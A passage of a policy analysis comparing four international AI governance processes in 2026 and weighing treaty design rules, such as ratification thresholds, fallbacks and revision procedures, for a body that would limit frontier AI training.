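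China's legislature ratified the treaty on 6 November in a one-sentence decision, which Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) carries in full. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first to ratify and that there were 38 founding members, Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reported. More countries had presumably signed after the ceremony. The spokesman also said the organisation was still being set up.

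These announcements give the organisation's aims, its seat in Shanghai and its founding members, but not its voting rules, the number of ratifications the treaty needs or how governments negotiated the text. If members decide by majority, a country that joins could be bound by decisions it opposed. If China has a veto or extra votes, the organisation would resemble the early Intelsat. Nearly all founding treaties set the number of ratifications they need, but if this one does not, the Vienna Convention's default of unanimous consent would apply.

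The organisation went from proposal to signature in a year, which is quick for a treaty among dozens of states. Its declared purposes probably explain much of this speed. The ministry says the organisation will promote international cooperation and the safe, fair development of AI, and the spokesman emphasised practical help for developing countries. None of these aims would require a member to limit its own AI. For a country with few computers and AI engineers, joining offers possible benefits and has few obvious drawbacks, apart from the risk of annoying the US government.

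Russia's behaviour shows how much a state's willingness to agree depends on the subject. It signed this treaty in July, but in November it refused to let 127 other states use the word "negotiate" about weapons.

### American and Chinese positions in November 2026

On 19 November, as delegates in Geneva were putting brackets around the weapons mandate, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia were in Shenzhen for a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. President Trump promised there to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026). He argued that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*, 2026).

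According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), President Xi called on the United States and China to address AI's security risks together and to keep the technology under human control. He also urged the other leaders to keep trade and technology open, a request that clearly applies to the advanced chips that the United States will not sell to China. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists the controls on those chips among the large disputes that the meeting left unresolved.

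Each country's position suits its circumstances. The United States has the strongest AI companies and would lose the most from common limits. China is some months behind, wants access to chips and gains influence by hosting an organisation that the United States has not joined. Xi's call for human control may also be sincere, but China has not offered to open its own systems to outside inspection, which would be a harder test of that sincerity.

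The American position has also changed quickly. In September 2024 the Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which it had done much to shape, and that signature still stands. A change of president then turned the country from a drafter of AI rules into an opponent of them, and another could reverse that. Drafters should not treat the current position as fixed, since a lasting treaty would have to survive several changes of president.

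The refusal of global rules may not extend to a deal between the United States and China. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence, without giving a definition. Two parties need no voting threshold, and neither can be outvoted. But the agreement binds neither government until someone writes down what the guardrails are. The United States had also tightened its chip controls just before the meeting.

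### The four processes compared

| | Weapons talks (CCW) | Council of Europe treaty | UN panel and dialogue | World AI Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who called it | the treaty's parties | Committee of Ministers | General Assembly | China |
| Who took part | 128 parties, with observers | 46 members, the EU and 11 other states | all 193 UN members | 38 founding members |
| Decision rule | consensus | members vote, but sought consensus | adopted without a vote, then a majority vote on the panel's members | not given in China's announcements |
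| Openness | some open sessions, final drafting closed | states-only drafting group, some drafts released | consultations with outside groups | drafting not described in China's announcements |
| Time taken | since 2014, no treaty yet | about two years, after nearly three of preparation | eleven months | one year from proposal to signature |
| How binding | undecided | binding, with wide exemptions | not binding | a treaty, with aims of cooperation |
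| How it takes effect | a protocol would need consensus, then 20 ratifications | five ratifications, three of them by members | on adoption | ratification, number not given in China's announcements |
| December 2026 | a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 | one ratification, by the EU | panel appointed, second dialogue due in 2027 | China has ratified, organisation being set up |

The table does not show which procedures work best, because the states were agreeing to very different things. The weapons talks have the strictest decision rule and the worst record. But the General Assembly also used consensus, in effect, when it adopted its resolution on the panel without a vote, and it finished in eleven months. That resolution let 40 scientists write a report and did not require any state to give up weapons, markets or secrets.

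Of the four processes, those that ask less of states have generally moved faster. The panel and the Shanghai organisation took about a year, and neither has announced a duty that would restrict what its members do with AI. The Council of Europe's treaty creates duties and took longer, but it exempts national security and leaves each state to decide how to deal with companies. The weapons talks concern something that the strongest armies want to keep. The order by speed might well have been the same if all four had used the same rules.

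The negotiations also differed in membership, which makes them harder to compare. China could invite sympathetic governments, and the Council of Europe started from members with a common human rights court, while the weapons talks include the states most likely to object. Easy subjects tend to have friendly participants because governments choose participants with the subject in mind. With four cases and at least three differences that would each predict the same results, nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

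It is also unclear whether secrecy helps negotiators agree. The Council of Europe closed its drafting group to outsiders and had a text in about a year. The parties in Geneva also met behind closed doors, but their text got shorter every few hours.

Single episodes are more informative than the ranking, because the subject and the participants stay the same while one thing changes. The Assembly created the panel without a vote, and when the United States objected in February 2026, it voted and carried on. That is good evidence that a voting rule can keep a non-binding body going when a powerful state turns against it. The Geneva drafts show which words negotiators removed, in what order and at whose insistence, and a veto is the obvious explanation for why 66 or more willing parties gave way to so few. A vote might still not have produced a useful treaty, since Russia and the United States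 could have declined to join it.

The four cases provide almost no evidence about durability, because the oldest text is two and a half years old and not yet in force. They provide even less about rules for the most advanced AI, because none involved asking the United States or China to accept a limit on the systems its companies build.

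## Which rules would matter most for a body that sets binding AI rules

Several writers have proposed ways to create a body that could limit the most capable AI systems. Their plans differ mainly on who would write the rules and whether work could start without the United States and China.

### Four ways to found it

Guerreschi and Savio, in *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention*, propose repeating the American process, in which five states met at Annapolis and called the Philadelphia convention that wrote the Constitution. About seven countries would design the process, recruit dozens more and convene an open assembly. Their model is the Philadelphia convention, where the state delegations decided by simple majority, and their charter would become binding once 65 per cent of the participating countries had ratified it. The United States and China could join at any point,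 perhaps with somewhat more voting power than the others. If they never joined, the other countries would build advanced AI of their own.

Neither the United States nor China would need such an assembly the way Rhode Island needed the union. Guerreschi and Savio also make a small historical error when they say that state legislatures ratified the Constitution. Special conventions did, which let the drafters bypass the state governments. Drafters of an AI charter would have no similar way around governments.

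Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, prefer a framework convention with protocols. Because most frameworks are vague, they propose a hybrid in which states write firm duties and a way to verify them into the main text wherever they already agree, and leave the rest to protocols. Those duties might include a ban on systems that anyone could easily misuse. The convention would also list protocols that its members must negotiate, possibly within set periods. They argue that one broad treaty could keep the United States and its allies from building one set of rules while China and developing countries build another.

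Villalobos and Maas themselves raise the best objection to starting with a framework convention. States tend to choose a framework because they are stuck, so the protocols will be hard to agree on too. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force 11 years after the climate convention did, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after. The two protocols to the biodiversity convention took 10 and 21 years. The Montreal Protocol took only four months after the ozone convention, but industry had substitutes for the chemicals it restricted. A list of compulsory protocols would help less than Villalobos and Maas hope, because states that are required to negotiate can still fail to agree. For example, governments missed their own deadline for the annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement.

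In *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Jianyun Huang proposes a body that shares the name of China's World AI Cooperation Organization but would be much stronger. It would set binding safety standards for civilian AI, monitor compliance and run a fund to transfer technology to poorer countries. It would start with a framework and add protocols later, and states would have equal standing in its plenary. Huang concedes that the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, took many years to conclude, and that the differing interests of the agency's members often produce deadlock.

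A bigger difficulty is that this design would require the leading AI states to accept binding standards from a plenary where they might hold two votes out of nearly 200, and to pay into the fund as well. But the same equal standing would attract other states. Opening membership to all states is the easy part, as China's actual organisation shows. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared it with 14 other AI bodies and agreements a month before governments signed its treaty. It was open to any state, with no test of shared values, but it scored only one out of five on a measure of whether it had a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

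The fourth plan starts with the leading AI states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that AI far more capable than people would destroy humanity. The United States and China would form an Executive Council and decide by consensus. Other countries could join the treaty and propose amendments, but only the Council could adopt them. The Council could choose to admit more members. The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations (basic calculations), about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

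Consensus would let the Council's members block enforcement against themselves. An inspection of a suspicious site needs the Council's consent, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) describes the same weakness in the nuclear regime, where states with Security Council vetoes can shield themselves and their allies. Scher and colleagues rely on national intelligence services and whistleblower protections to compensate for this.

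*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same limits but the opposite procedure. Its council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and each has one vote. Any eight members could order an inspection anywhere. That is a better way to run an inspectorate, but it is hard to imagine either the United States or China ratifying it.

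Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and they propose working towards the treaty in stages, starting with joint declarations, then secure lines between officials, and only later limits on training. A small part of this is under way. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI risks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Days earlier, Campbell had judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks (*The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, 2026). President Trump's rejection of global rules in November fits Campbell's doubts about a sweeping agreement.

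### What is particular to AI

AI changes faster than treaties do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would have fallen by a factor of about 17 in the 31 months since the Council of Europe adopted its AI treaty. To hold ability constant, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to drop to about 1.2 × 10²² after four years and about 4 × 10²¹ after five, which is below the level at which their draft requires any reporting. They would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient, which is much harder to police than large collections of chips.

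Very few states can build the most capable systems, so an agreement between two governments could restrain more of the danger than one among a hundred others. But Scher and colleagues think the next country would catch up in a couple of years if the agreement had no way to restrain others. Drafters also have to deal with Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but could hardly be named as a required ratifier because most governments do not recognise it as a state. Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections through a three-way arrangement with the IAEA and the United States, and a similar arrangement could cover chips.

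Companies build most of these systems, but they are not parties to treaties. A government has to ratify a treaty and then pass laws that its companies will obey, and the companies can lobby at both stages and afterwards. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns that with a fixed expiry date, companies would know when to press governments not to renew, and developers who expected the limits to lapse would spend the last months preparing for a burst of training. But companies do not all want the same thing. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. A company that wants to slow down only if its rivals do has a reason to support a treaty.

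To find out whether someone has trained a forbidden model, inspectors would also have to check code, data and records that companies hide from competitors and governments hide from each other. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets inspectors read these on site but not take away any storage device. It also requires any cluster larger than 16 high-end chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to sit in a monitored facility. Hidden sites would remain a problem. According to *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, the IAEA detected Iraq's covert nuclear programme in 1991 partly with help from intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

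### Ten founding states

Suppose ten states have written an AI treaty and each decides independently whether to ratify it. Eight of them each have a 90 per cent chance of ratifying. The other two, the leading AI states, each have a 50 per cent chance.

If all ten must ratify, the chance of success is 0.9⁸ × 0.5², or about 11 per cent. If any seven are enough, the answer depends on how many leaders ratify:

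- Both do 25 per cent of the time. Five of the other eight are then enough, which is 99.5 per cent likely.
- One does 50 per cent of the time. Six of the others are needed, which is 96.2 per cent likely.
- Neither does 25 per cent of the time. Seven of the others are needed, which is 81.3 per cent likely.

Multiplying each pair and adding the results gives 93 per cent. The rules that require one or both leaders leave out the cases that no longer count.

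| Ratifications needed | Treaty takes effect | Treaty takes effect with both leaders in it |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 11% | 11% |
| Any seven | 93% | 25% |
| Any seven, including at least one leader | 73% | 25% |
| Any seven, including both leaders | 25% | 25% |

With ten participants, Guerreschi and Savio's 65 per cent threshold would become the any-seven rule, since 6.5 rounds up to seven. About one in five successes under this rule include neither leader, and about half include only one, so it looks by far the best only if one ignores who has joined.

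The last column is the same for every rule except unanimity. As long as each leader's chance of ratifying stays at 50 per cent, changing the rule cannot make it more likely that both join. It only affects what happens when one of them stays out. A rule helps much more if it makes the leaders more likely to ratify.

One way to do that is a clause that binds each leader only while the other is also a party. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had a similar provision, under which notice of termination from one member would end the treaty for all. If the clause raised each leader's chance from 50 to 70 per cent, the both-leaders rule would succeed about 49 per cent of the time (0.7² × 0.995).

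The both-leaders rule already gives part of this assurance, since neither leader is bound until the other has ratified. The clause adds protection if the rival later withdraws. Nobody knows whether that protection makes a difference of 20 percentage points, and the figure is an assumption.

The clause may be more useful with the any-seven rule. Suppose the treaty takes effect once seven states are bound, and a leader counts towards the seven only if the other leader also ratifies. If each leader has a 70 per cent chance of ratifying, the treaty takes effect about 90 per cent of the time, and both leaders are in it 49 per cent of the time. The eight other states could hire staff and train inspectors while they waited for the leaders, and a leader could not prevent the organisation from being set up by declining to ratify.

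The example's weakest assumption is that the two leaders decide independently, because they watch each other closely. If they always made the same choice, each still with a 50 per cent chance of agreeing, the both-leaders rule would succeed about 50 per cent of the time without any clause. Getting the two governments to act together would therefore help about as much as making each more willing to agree.

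### An order of importance

A conference that could get only some of its procedures right should prioritize them in this order: who must ratify, the fallback, the adoption rule, the revision rule, openness and the date.

**Who must ratify.** The ratification rule largely decides whether a treaty includes the states it is meant to govern. For AI, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026) argues that any global approach needs both the United States and China. Short lists of required ratifiers have also worked far better than the test ban treaty's long one. Drafters should therefore require ratification by the United States and China, or make each one's obligations depend on the other's ratification, and name no other state. The historical evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from a handful of treaties that also differed in subject, but each additional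 required ratifier is still one more state that can block the treaty.

A fallback shaped the deal in both the three-round bargaining example and South Africa, although nobody used it. The experiments on deadlines involve small sums and strangers, and South Africa is one country, but both agree with the theory.

If an AI conference fails, companies go on building, which suits the leading AI states well enough. Drafters therefore need a way to make failure worse for those states. Villalobos and Maas suggest that members could open their markets only to countries that meet international standards. The European Union is large enough to try this, but Huang notes that its AI Act has not yet influenced other countries as hoped. The fallback if talks fail ranks second rather than first because it is the rule drafters have the least control over.

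**The adoption rule** determines how strict the text is, as the shrinking drafts in Geneva showed. It matters less than in a national assembly, because an outvoted state can decline to ratify. Without a veto, the leading AI states would lack the votes to block a text, as Chile's right did, so they need protection at ratification. If they have it, the conference can adopt its text by two-thirds without giving every other government a veto. The majority might still write a treaty the leading states reject, but they would at least have to reject it openly, whereas under consensus they could quietly weaken the text.

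**The revision rule** has the largest body of evidence in this field. That evidence links easier amendment to constitutions that last longer, but it covers only national constitutions. The best treaty evidence comes mostly from the Montreal Protocol, under which numbers can be changed quickly and duties only slowly. That arrangement would suit AI. In a version proposed by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change the training limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

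It is harder to decide what should happen to the limits if members cannot agree on a revision. Finke surveyed eight arms and environmental treaties and found that none specified when its aim would be achieved and the treaty would end. Finke proposes limits that last five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. If members then reject those conditions, they can agree to extend the limits by two years or let them end, so a government that dislikes the limits would only have to wait.

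Scher and colleagues propose a treaty with no end date, so the limits would stay until the United States and China both agreed to lift them, which would favour whichever of them wanted limits. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters in that time. Finke would require only four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a large AI data centre, so that members could react before an outsider caught up. The shorter notice period makes the treaty easier to sign but also to abandon.

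**Openness.** The evidence on openness is mixed, and neither the Federal Reserve study nor the study of 138 constitutions helps much in predicting whether a government will ratify a treaty. Drafting the inspection clauses in closed sessions and then publishing them would probably bring most of the benefit.

**The date.** I rank the date last because evidence from laboratory experiments and peace talks gives little reason to hurry, and because a date gets most of its force from the fallback, meaning what happens if the body misses it. Even if dangerous AI is close and speed matters most, announcing a date with no consequence for missing it does not make a conference faster.

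Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review the proposals made since 2023 and recommend a conditional treaty. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* explains that the limits would apply only when serious threats such as loss of control came too close, so nobody would have to guess in advance which year they would be needed. However, someone would have to decide when that point had been reached, and governments would fight over who made that decision. Scher and colleagues add that researchers cannot reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous abilities, so the decision might come too late.

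### The case for putting revision first

A reasonable critic could rank the revision rule first, followed by ratification, adoption, the fallback, openness and the date. At a threefold gain each year, a treaty with a fixed number in it would be nearly useless within five years, even if it had the right members. A treaty that members can revise quickly could start with terms mild enough for both leading AI states and tighten them later, as the Montreal Protocol did. Intelsat's lopsided interim agreement also led to fairer terms. The larger sample also supports this order.

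Governments can foresee that an easily tightened treaty could later bind them in ways they never accepted, so the United States and China would demand a veto over revisions before they ratified it. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives them one, which means it could be revised only as fast as those two countries can agree. Members of the Montreal Protocol avoided this problem partly because everyone knew which chemicals the limits covered, and nobody can yet draw up such a list for AI.

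The choice between the two orders depends on what the body is for. If it writes testing standards or rules for reporting incidents, the leading AI states give up little by joining, and the greater danger is that the rules go out of date, so revision should come first. If it caps the training of the most capable systems, the two leading states give up a great deal by joining, and a treaty that is quick to revise would limit very little training if neither of them joined.
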